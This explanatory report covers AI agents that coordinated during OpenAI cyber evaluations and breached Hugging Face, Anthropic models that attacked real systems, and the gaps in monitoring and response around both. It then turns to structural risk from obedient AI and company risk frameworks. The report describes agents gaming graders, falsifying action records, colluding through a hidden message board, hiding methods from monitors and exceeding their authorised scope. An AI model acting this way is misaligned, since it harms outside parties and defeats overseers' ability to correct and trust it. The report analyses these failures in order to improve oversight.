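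The agents didn't need the attack in order to pass, because they had worked out how to calculate the flags within hours of setting up the board. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, which describes a grader that also checks the method, and they assumed that OpenAI used it. Much of what followed was an attempt to fool a check that OpenAI was not using. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the peak hour, and 97 showed an interest in information about the grader or access to it.

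Some agents behaved much better than others. A few read the message board, judged the activity unethical and declined to take part. OpenAI reports that some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data, which qualifies the Cooperative AI Foundation's statement that there was no evidence of agents trying to stop the others. Wijk and colleagues found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. The evaluation did not measure any of these differences, so an agent that declined to take part could receive the same score as one that led the attack.

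OpenAI is now making wider use of graders that judge how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did, and that reward it for recognising a broken task and stopping. The reward for stopping seems more promising, because these agents already believed that a grader would check their method and responded by trying to disguise it. They developed ways to falsify records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contain falsified entries, all of them apparently small tests. OpenAI states in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless the monitors use different records from the ones the investigators received.

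### Monitors that ran elsewhere

Before the incident, OpenAI used chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an AI system reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It covered many of the company's largest training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the evaluations in this incident. The evaluations also lacked the safeguards that customers had, namely system prompts, filters and a second model that reviews risky actions before an agent carries them out.

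In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had deliberately left its deployment safeguards off because the evaluation was meant to test cyber abilities. That is a good reason to remove a filter that blocks hacking, and perhaps a system prompt that tells agents to stay within bounds, because either could lower the score. It does not explain the missing monitor, because a monitor that only reads and alerts staff would not change the score. Many of OpenAI's protections applied when a model was released to customers, and the research model was never going to be released.

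OpenAI later measured how often models try to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that the protections missing during the incident, the system prompt and software it uses for customers, could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold.

### A repair that left the cause in place

The responders who investigated the alert on 27 June linked the activity to ExploitGym agents that were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After the server failed on 4 July, responders found that it had an unauthorised administrator. They took it offline, withdrew the shared login, blocked the flaw the agents had used, reported it to the software's maker and built a new server. Evaluations resumed on 7 July.

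This was a sensible way to repair a compromised server, and it also erased the message board as a side effect. But the agents had a new board by the next day, because they still faced impossible tasks and shared a server, and the model was still used to looking for such channels. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the old board and the unintended internet access existed. When the company later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model, it found that serious cases of unauthorised communication had risen sharply as training went on.

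According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or see its significance. Other employees knew about it, at least in part, because the June responders had identified it, but the company's incident procedures did not treat it as important. OpenAI now plans a list of events that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs.

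OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company first understood the incident "primarily as a security issue" and only later as the result of misaligned models. This wider view brought more cases to light. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that by late September OpenAI had notified dozens of outside parties about misaligned activity by its models during training and evaluation. Some of this activity was what OpenAI calls "agent spam", in which agents post material on other people's websites. Such posts can be a nuisance for the sites' owners without fitting any traditional category of security incident.

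### Was the problem already known?

A simpler account is that OpenAI defined the problem correctly but neglected to act on it. Amodei and colleagues had included reward hacking in their 2016 list of problems. OpenAI had monitors that could look for it but did not run them on these evaluations. The company says it did not extend its safeguards to all internal evaluations. In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, the blogger thezvi called the incident a "colossal failure of supervision and procedure", on top of the failures of alignment and infrastructure.

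The best evidence for this reading is OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. Many acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, and one reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." That agent's reasoning alone would have justified an alarm, even if the monitor had no information about the rest of the group. So treating runs as separate units made it easy to underestimate what the group could do, but the attack could still have been detected.

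OpenAI's claim has two weaknesses, however. First, it concerns the company's current monitoring system, which OpenAI used lessons from the incident to make better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so the claim doesn't establish what the earlier version would have caught. Second, an alert helps only if someone acts on it. On 27 June an alert did reach staff, who found the message board and let the run continue. Under OpenAI's new rules, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

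Neglect explains the missing monitors well. It also explains why so little happened after a team saw the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, since the team only had to make sure the right people knew. It does not explain why the grader ignored the agents' methods, or why responders who had found agents organising themselves saw no need to stop them. Those decisions make more sense if the people involved thought their job was to measure ability and protect servers.

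The two readings also overlap, because a definition of safety that covers customers' products but not internal tests leaves out a setting, even if its list of harms is complete. OpenAI's response suggests that it does not regard missing coverage as the whole problem either. As well as extending its monitors, it is changing its graders, its escalation rules and its training, which will teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

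Whether the omission deserves blame depends on the date. Before May, a message board on a package server would have been hard to predict. By the time evaluations resumed on 7 July, OpenAI's own staff had come across the board at least twice, so someone could clearly have identified the gap in advance with reasonable effort.

### What the outside investigators could examine

The independent evidence supports some of these judgements much better than others. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions: which models were involved, what their instructions were, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether ExploitGym had contributed, which OpenAI had asked them to include. The scope excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the causes in training, OpenAI's handling of the incident, and whether the behaviour belonged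 to a broader pattern. It also largely excluded the original message board, because the period in scope began on 26 June and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later.

The investigation therefore provides strong evidence about how the agents worked as a group and some evidence about the grader. OpenAI is the main source on the missing monitors and the decisions in June and July. Much of its account is embarrassing for the company, which makes it easier to believe. Its claim about what its monitors would have caught is more flattering, and the investigators' terms did not allow them to check it.

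The investigators took no payment and spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Even within the agreed scope, their findings depended on how much data they had. On the second visit, they worked with about 285 transcripts, which turned out to contain only about 30% of the relevant activity. They did not learn that agents had successfully falsified records until the third visit, when they had about 1,300 transcripts covering a little over 90% of the activity.

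Nobody could read all this in the time available, so the investigators left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and often adopting the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They found no case in which it lied to them, but they doubt they would have noticed if it had.

### Anthropic's four incidents

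Similar failures happened at Anthropic in runs that each involved a single agent. In September 2026 the company published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cyber evaluations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic found no coordination and no attempt to hide evidence.

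In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic later showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time, to other copies of the same model, and the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence of real systems in about 1% of cases. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. It also found that the model was reckless, meaning that it was willing to take harmful actions to finish the task.

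Anthropic made two boundary judgements similar to OpenAI's. It was also measuring ability with safeguards off, and its tests of conduct had never covered the situation that arose, a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no intended solution within its scope. Anthropic also initially attributed the problem to infrastructure. In July it described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, but in September it concluded that the models had been misaligned.

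The earlier diagnosis was more incomplete than wrong, since Anthropic still believes a working internet block would have prevented all four incidents. But restoring the block would not have changed the models. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. A separate case supports the later diagnosis. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had given it internet access on purpose, so a configuration error cannot explain those actions.

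The comparison suggests that agents can attack outsiders during a test even when every run really is separate, and that communication at OpenAI mainly added scale. It also shows the risk of relying too heavily on monitors that read a model's reasoning. Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind, designed to review transcripts afterwards, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing was real. Monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught the behaviour. OpenAI's agents were easier to catch by their reasoning because many of them wrote that they were out of bounds.

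Anthropic also had to widen its search. It first reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs that it thought could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. That review missed a set of runs that included the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cyber evaluations, and found nothing else as severe. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents on broader terms than it had at OpenAI. It has an initial eight weeks, access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and permission to speak to employees about confidential matters. It can therefore look for a wider pattern in the models' behaviour, which its agreement with OpenAI had ruled out.

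## Harm to institutions when every AI system does as told

The agents in the Hugging Face incident went far beyond what anyone had asked of them. Several researchers argue that AI could do severe harm even if developers prevented such behaviour completely, so that every AI system did what its owner wanted. It could do so by weakening institutions, meaning the markets, governments, courts and shared habits through which people get what they need. A small game shows how this could happen.

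### Two firms and their human checks

Two accounting firms audit companies' books for investors. At each firm, experienced staff review every audit and sometimes ask about things that look odd but break no written rule. Each firm could replace these reviewers with a fast, cheap and completely obedient AI system that approves any accounts that comply with the written rules.

Suppose each firm earns $10 million a year while both keep their reviewers. A firm that replaces them saves $2 million in wages and, because it works faster, takes $2 million in profit from a rival that keeps its own. But more fraud goes undetected. Investors can't tell which firm's audits are sound, so they trust all audits less, and each firm loses $3 million whenever either one replaces its reviewers. These invented figures give the following profits, in millions of dollars, with firm A's first.

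| | B keeps its reviewers | B replaces them |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its reviewers | 10, 10 | 5, 11 |
| A replaces them | 11, 5 | 6, 6 |

A earns $1 million more by replacing its reviewers, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both replace them, and each ends up with $6 million instead of $10 million. Investors who lose money to fraud are also worse off, but the table doesn't include them.

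Each system approved exactly the accounts its firm wanted approved, so testing either one would reveal no fault. An honest AI adviser, asked which choice was more profitable, would have recommended replacing the reviewers.

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If t is the cost to each firm, in millions of dollars, when one firm replaces its reviewers, then replacing them changes a firm's own profit by 4 − t, and if both firms do it, each firm's profit changes by 2 − 2t. The trap therefore exists only when t is between 1 and 4. Two firms that face the choice every year might also escape it, because each could keep its reviewers for as long as the other did. A firm that replaced its reviewers first would gain $1 million once and then lose $4 million in every later year. This is harder with dozens of firms, because nobody can easily tell who caused the loss of trust.

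### Structural risk

In 2019, discussions of AI risk mostly distinguished accidents, in which a system behaves in unintended ways, from misuse, in which a person uses it unethically. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories focus on the last step before the harm, and proposed also looking at structure, meaning the environment and incentives in which people make decisions. Harm that arises from structure, without any one system malfunctioning or being misused, is called structural risk. One sign of structural risk is that the danger would stay about the same if a single person or system behaved better. For example, if conscience led firm A to keep its reviewers, it would lose another $1 million and firm B would go on approving frauds.

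The European railways before the First World War are a historical example. The trains worked as intended, but their timetables interlocked, so a country had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. On one interpretation, which historians still debate, this helped turn a crisis into a general war that many governments entered for defensive reasons.

AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence. A country is less likely to attack if its target could strike back. If AI made hidden submarines and missiles easier to find, a government that feared losing its weapons might feel pressure to escalate first. Zwetsloot and Dafoe present this only as a possibility.

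Structure also affects how people build AI. In the Uber crash, the software did not recognise the woman as a pedestrian, but according to Zwetsloot and Dafoe the car detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that frequent braking would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. The crash was therefore an accident with a structural cause, so it is more useful to ask whether a harm has structural causes than to treat "structural" as a third category alongside accidents and misuse.

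### One or many people, one or many systems

Alignment is usually pictured as involving one person and one AI system. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) distinguishes four cases, depending on whether there are one or many people and one or many systems. The simplest is a single user with a single assistant. In the other three, for example, a user runs a team of agents, a city's residents share one traffic system, or rival firms each have their own agents. In the last case, as in the audit game, there may be no common owner whose wishes could settle a conflict.

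One argument is that the simplest case, in which one person delegates a task to one system, doesn't last. Once one person can do this, others will want to do the same, and the number of systems grows. Progress on alignment could even speed this up, because people delegate more to systems they trust.

Critch and Krueger also explain why the result could be worse than lost profits. They call AI technology "prepotent" if it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and people could not stop it, even if they all agreed to. Under their definition, an "AI system" can be any collection of automated decision-makers, so a whole industry could be prepotent even if no single machine in it is. Machines can operate without breathable air or drinkable water, so an unstoppable industry that gradually changed the atmosphere could kill people as a side effect.

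*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, describes how such an industry might form. Companies automate their management to act faster, then prefer to trade with other automated companies because those deals close faster. Eventually they supply one another in a closed "production web" that needs no human workers or customers, and so has no commercial reason to protect people.

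A good objection to this story is that companies have owners. If a company's AI systems serve its owners, it can automate as fully as its rivals and still pay its profits to them, and they will spend the money on food and clean air. If the owners end up starving, some system must have stopped serving them, so the story is about misalignment after all. The usual reply is that companies that reinvest everything outgrow those that pay their owners, so each owner faces a version of the auditors' choice. But an owner whose company grows more slowly may still be rich, so this reply works only if the larger companies outbid everyone else for land and energy or damage the shared environment. The objection also gives people who own no shares little reason to think they would be safe.

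### Goals that are easy to measure

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, describes a gradual loss of control that starts because some goals are easier to measure than others. A political campaign can try thousands of messages and count which ones win votes. Helping a voter work out which candidate would bring about the society they want is much harder, because there is nothing comparable to count. Machine learning can search far more strategies than people can, so it widens the gap between how well we can pursue goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not.

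A police force might tell an AI system to reduce reported crime. At first the system does this by preventing crime. Later it switches to discouraging complaints and hiding failures, which works better. Officials notice and improve the measure, but the new measure eventually fails too. In time, correcting the measures becomes too complex for people, and they have to automate that as well. Christiano expects people to get richer for a while, and there may never be a time when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

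Christiano's story is often cited to support the claim that alignment is not enough, but he presents it as what happens if people *fail* to solve intent alignment, which he defines narrowly as a system trying to do what its operator wants. If the police chief wants safe streets and the system suppresses complaints, the system is misaligned. The story supports the broader claim only if the chief wants good figures, because then the system does what the chief wants and the residents still suffer. Such a chief doesn't seem far-fetched, since many organisations already reward whatever they can measure.

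### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed version of the argument. It says that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. These systems also need people to work, think and fight for them, so they can't neglect people entirely. The paper argues that the second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. If AI replaces people in most roles, both forms of influence weaken, and this can happen while each AI system follows its instructions correctly.

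Most people can buy coffee because they earn money from work, as do the farmers, drivers and baristas who supply it. Kulveit and colleagues report that for over a century, about 60% of US economic output went to pay for labour. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages shrink, people have less to spend, and companies produce less for them. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose to firms that don't, as in the audit game. Young people may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would make employers more dependent on AI.

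Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably on investments or state payments but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities. Absolute disempowerment requires much stronger assumptions, because people would have to let it happen while they still owned companies and voted.

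The argument about culture is more speculative. Harmful ideas have always depended on people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them. AI systems that write, recommend and read material could keep such an idea alive without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users and journalists wrote about it, their articles became training data, and people could later prompt similar behaviour from a different company's model with a few lines of text. But the harm was small, as they admit. Sydney is also weak evidence about obedient systems that no longer need a human audience, since the persona was unwanted and spread largely because people found it fascinating.

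Großmann describes a cultural effect that AI systems can have even when they obey. People judge AI systems by their own preferences, but using the systems can change those preferences. Someone who talks to AI companions every day may become more willing to let AI make decisions. Each reply could satisfy the user's current wishes while helping to change them. It is then unclear whether the user has been harmed, because they would answer differently before and after the change.

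The argument about the state has the best historical support. Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, and Kulveit and colleagues cite research that links this need to the spread of schooling and political rights. They also point to "rentier states", which rely on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might resemble one. The comparison has limits, since Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, but Norway still needs its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers.

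Soldiers and police officers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and knowing this restrains rulers. An AI security force that always did as told would remove that restraint, so better alignment with the government would leave citizens less protected from a bad one.

The three systems may not correct each other. For example, the state could tax AI profits and give the money to people who have lost their wages. Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens would then depend on the state for their income just when the state had stopped depending on them for tax revenue. The payments might still be the right policy, but they would make it more important that the state stays accountable.

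### Does alignment add up?

Großmann states the general principle as "Alignment does not compose." Two aligned systems can form a group that behaves badly. Even an aligned group has to deal with other groups, institutions and incentives that change in response, so each level needs its own solution.

The evidence supports a weaker claim than the principle itself. Großmann cites the laboratory results on agent teams described earlier, along with simulations by De Marzo and colleagues in which conformity pushed populations of AI agents towards the opposite of their members' default positions. But Großmann concedes that none of these studies establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. They show only that present safety training doesn't guarantee good group behaviour.

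Much also depends on what "aligned" means. If it means doing what the system's owner wants, the audit game proves that aligned systems can produce a bad result, though not that they often will. If it means always acting in humanity's interest, aligned systems will rarely cause bad results, almost by definition. But then the obedient audit systems were never aligned, and neither is any product that a firm would buy to beat its competitors. If one developer sold an audit system that refused, for the public's sake, to replace human reviewers, the incentives in the game would lead both firms to buy from someone else. So the wider definition doesn't remove the problem unless every developer adopts it or a government requires them to.

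### Institutions under load

Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) consider the nearer future in *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*. They assume that AI systems share their users' intentions and values, but not that AI replaces most workers. They treat an institution as a loop that takes in requests, processes them and announces decisions, which people can then contest. They argue that AI can strain each stage by increasing the volume of requests, by making decisions too numerous or opaque to review, and by making people's opinions more alike or harder to change.

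The clearest example is public comments on proposed regulations, which US agencies often have to consider. Writing a comment used to take an evening, and that effort kept the number manageable. Suppose an agency can read 1,000 comments and 1,000 people send one each, so it reads them all. Someone who uses AI to send ten different, well-argued comments gets about ten times as much attention. If everyone does this, 10,000 comments arrive, the agency reads a random tenth of them, and on average each person again has one comment read. Anyone who still writes a single comment by hand has only a 10% chance of having it read. This can happen even if every comment is polite, accurate and exactly what its sender wanted.

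The agency could use AI to sort the comments, but a strict filter would reject some real citizens and a lenient one would let the flood through. It could also introduce fees or complicated forms, but these favour people with money and lawyers. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend ways to verify that a submission comes from a real person without revealing that person's identity. Limiting each verified person to one comment would solve the problem in this example, so the harm, though real, may not be hard to prevent.

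Something similar happened without AI after the 2020 US election, when activists sent so many public records requests that Maricopa County, Arizona, had to divert substantial staff time from running elections. Some of the paper's other examples fit its thesis less well. In January 2024, robocalls with a synthetic version of President Biden's voice reached an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters and discouraged them from voting in the primary, but this was clearly misuse. The sycophantic GPT-4o update failed to meet its developer's own standard, so better alignment would have helped.

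Australia's Robodebt scheme used software that did what the government wanted and damaged the institution that used it. The scheme automatically demanded repayments from people who had received welfare. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) reports that a Royal Commission called it a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and that public trust in the agencies responsible fell sharply. Robodebt did not need advanced AI, and officials bear most of the blame. The Royal Commission shows that a working democracy can eventually investigate and condemn such a scheme.

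### Aligned AI as part of the solution

These arguments tend to account for AI only in the hands of competitors, although everyone else would have it too. In the audit game, both firms' advisers could predict the fall in trust and draft a contract under which a firm that replaced its reviewers paid the other $2 million. If the other firm kept its reviewers, a firm would then earn $10 million by keeping its own and $9 million by replacing them. If the other firm replaced its reviewers, it would earn $7 million by keeping its own and $6 million by replacing them. Each firm would do better to keep its reviewers whatever the other did, and each would earn $4 million more than if both replaced them.

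Firms can sign such contracts today, but with dozens of parties, finding out what each would accept is slow and expensive. AI could make this much cheaper. It could also read every new law for citizens who don't have time, and warn them when their influence is shrinking. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend AI delegates that represent people's interests, better forecasting, and tools for collective bargaining. Solving alignment would make these tools far more trustworthy, which is a strong reason to expect it to reduce structural risk as well.

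How much aligned AI would help depends on who takes part in the bargaining. Investors weren't party to the auditors' contract and benefited only because their interests happened to coincide with the firms'. The selling agents in Anthropic's experiment coordinated well, and their customers paid more. A company's loyal adviser might draft excellent arguments against a rule that would protect the public. Aligned AI therefore helps most when the people who stand to lose have advisers about as good as the advisers of those who stand to gain, and someone can enforce what they agree.

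### Competition and regulation

Firms have often gained by cutting safety, and governments have often stopped them. A fine of just over $1 million would be enough to make both accounting firms keep their reviewers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observe that countries already use regulation and legal liability this way, and that the main obstacle is usually that regulators lack money and expertise. Agreements between countries are harder because no authority stands above them, but rivals have managed some, including the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Institutions also adapted to the printing press and the internet without an advance plan.

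Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues answer that AI is developing so fast that institutions may have years to adapt where they once had decades. Kulveit and colleagues give a more fundamental answer, which is that past governments restrained companies partly because they needed the support of workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and AI might remove that need. History is therefore a good guide while governments still depend on their citizens, but a poor guide to what happens afterwards, because no government has yet stopped depending on them. This makes early regulation more valuable, since people would be using their influence while they still had it.

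The gradual scenarios may also be too smooth. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) points out that they assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. Angry voters, a collapse in consumer spending or a war could interrupt that progress long before disempowerment is complete. Such interruptions might be terrible, but they would also give people a chance to change course.

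### What would count as evidence

Nobody has observed AI systems disempowering a society while doing as told. The evidence consists of historical comparisons, laboratory experiments with imperfectly aligned agents, and cases such as Robodebt. The links between these pieces of evidence rest on argument, especially the step from weaker institutions to permanent loss of control or extinction. Estimates of the probability are personal judgements. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction.

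The thesis is also hard to refute as it stands. In relative disempowerment, the economy grows, crime falls and public services improve, so both good and bad outcomes are consistent with the thesis. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures such as labour's share of output, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the proportion of popular culture that people create. These are useful, but they mostly measure how much AI does rather than how much control people have. A business owner who lets AI choose suppliers, for example, may have more control over the business than before. Kulveit and colleagues list the difference between helping people and displacing them as an open research question.

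It would be more informative to check whether people can still change what institutions do. The table suggests some observations of this kind.

| Where to look | Would support the thesis | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that keep human checks | They lose business even when their work is better | They keep their customers, or rules protect them |
| Household income | Wages fall, and investments and state payments don't replace them | Households keep their share of income as wages fall |
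| Governments funded by AI profits | They ignore voters more than similar governments do | They stay as responsive as before |
| Harmful ideas | AI systems keep spreading them after people lose interest | They fade when people lose interest |
| Attempts to reverse automation | Voters or managers decide to reverse it and can't | They reverse it at a bearable cost |

In each case, someone would have to verify that the AI systems had followed their instructions, since harm from disobedient systems would be an argument for better alignment. Comparing places that adopt AI early with similar places that adopt it late would also help, because wages and trust in government can fall for many reasons besides AI.

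*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) suggests that a single organisation could start by asking whether an AI system improves or degrades its ability to correct errors. Suppose a benefits office makes 100,000 decisions a year, gets 1,000 of them wrong, and corrects 600 of those after complaints. An AI system then halves the errors to 500, but its decisions are so hard to contest that the office corrects only 50. A test of the system would show half as many errors, but the number of people left with a wrong decision would rise from 400 to 450.

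## What laws, institutes and company frameworks count as a risk

Official lists of AI risks mostly leave out the slow harms to institutions described above. Once a law or company framework names a risk, people build an evaluation for it, set a threshold for unacceptable results, and define when somebody must act. A harm that is not on the list usually has no evaluation or threshold, so nobody has to respond to it.

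In August 2026, OpenAI tested Astra, a model it had not yet released, and found large advances in coding and hacking. The company's framework has a "Critical" level for cyber abilities, and OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out this level. OpenAI could reach that conclusion because it had a category, a test and a threshold for cyber abilities, but it had none of these for sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update in April 2025.

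### Five lists of risks

The European Union has the widest list. Its AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to the most capable of these models, those with "systemic risk". According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a provider identifies which risks its model might pose, starting from broad types that include risks to public health, public security, fundamental rights and society. Every provider must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination and harm to democratic processes are only examples to consider, and a provider may conclude that its model does not pose them on a systemic scale.

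OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is much narrower. It tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. It covers severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a risk is included only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. A harm that builds up over many years and could in principle be undone therefore doesn't qualify, however large it becomes. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework was still the foundation of its approach, when it published a second document on how it meets Californian and EU rules.

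Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 since July, covers catastrophic risks, mainly from chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned models, and automated research. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, misaligned models, and AI that speeds up AI research. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models but has no power to regulate.

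| | Main risks | When someone has to act | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code (*Safety and Security Chapter*) | Four compulsory risks, plus others the provider identifies | Before a model goes on the EU market, and after serious incidents | A report to the EU's AI Office |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | When a model reaches the High or Critical level | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical |
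| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage, automated research | On the policy's own reporting schedule | Risk Reports, some with outside review |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons, cyber, manipulation, misalignment and AI research | When a model reaches a critical capability level | A safety review and stronger protection |
| UK AI Security Institute | Serious risks with security implications | No legal trigger, since companies give access voluntarily | Advice to companies and government |

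The lists largely agree about weapons, and most include some form of loss of control. None has a separate heading for failures among agents that work for different people.

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds depend on what a model can do, so a weak model that a hospital or a welfare office uses carelessly will never reach them. Reaching a threshold also doesn't settle what the company will do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the change, notes that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to the Critical level when it published the framework, and that cyber was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment.

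The companies also do most of the measuring themselves. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, supports the levels DeepMind added below its critical ones but criticises the framework for still relying on internal judgement. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* similarly notes that Anthropic's reports increase transparency but rest largely on self-reporting. The reviewers still thought it better for a company to admit its constraints than to leave in place promises it would not keep.

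### Two changes of scope in 2025

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The original plans covered weapons, loss of control, biased outputs, systemic discrimination and effects on democracy. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government announced that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

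Kyle argued that a government's main job is to keep its citizens safe, and that the change would help Britain adopt AI and grow its economy. He also said that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If that is right, the new name mainly described what the staff were already doing. The institute's 2025 research agenda still included AI's influence on what people believe and do.

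But the announcement did mean that the public could no longer expect the institute to examine bias. Both of Kyle's reasons support giving that job to someone else, and neither implies that bias is rare or harmless. The government did not create another institute to test advanced models for bias.

OpenAI changed the scope of its framework two months later. The first version, from December 2023, had tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI could not release a model that still rated "high" in any of these after safeguards. Persuasion never stopped a release, but OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion and "low" for the other three.

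OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* described the 2025 version as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". OpenAI said in the framework's list of changes that it would instead deal with persuasion through the Model Spec, limits on using its products for political campaigns and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

The other means are useful, but they mostly work after release and against customers who break the rules. Under the old framework, a very persuasive model could fail a test before anyone had misused it. Difficulty measuring persuasion can't fully explain the change, since OpenAI had been measuring it for more than a year. The requirement that harm be immediate or irreversible seems a more likely reason, because a model would shift opinion one conversation at a time.

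Keeping the old category probably wouldn't have helped prevent the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, which reached all users ten days after this change. The category covered whether a model could change people's minds, while the updated model was too quick to agree with them.

Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. It covers models that could systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. The EU Code requires an assessment of the same risk, and OpenAI has signed the Code, so OpenAI has to consider manipulation for the European market even though its own framework no longer tracks it. This is a good reason to have more than one list of risks, since a company can revise only its own.

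### When the rules take effect

Many rules take effect when a company releases a model. According to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, the EU Code requires a provider to send the AI Office its safety report before placing a model on the market. ALLAI notes that providers should also go through the Code's risk process before a large training run. But the report may never come due if a company doesn't put the model on the market.

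US practice in the summer of 2026 had the same weakness. At the government's request, OpenAI first gave its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. On 8 July, Axios reported that the Trump administration had approved a broad launch. The same day, agents inside OpenAI, most of them running the internal research model, set up the message board they used in the attack on Hugging Face. Officials had checked the model that customers would get, but their approval process gave them no occasion to examine the research model.

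A release trigger does have advantages, because release happens on a definite date that outsiders can see and most people are exposed to a model only afterwards. Internal use is harder to define. A developer may train hundreds of experimental versions in a year and discard nearly all of them. A government that had to approve each one would either slow research greatly or stop reviewing the applications properly.

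Three proposals in the US Congress, none of which is law, handle this problem differently. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
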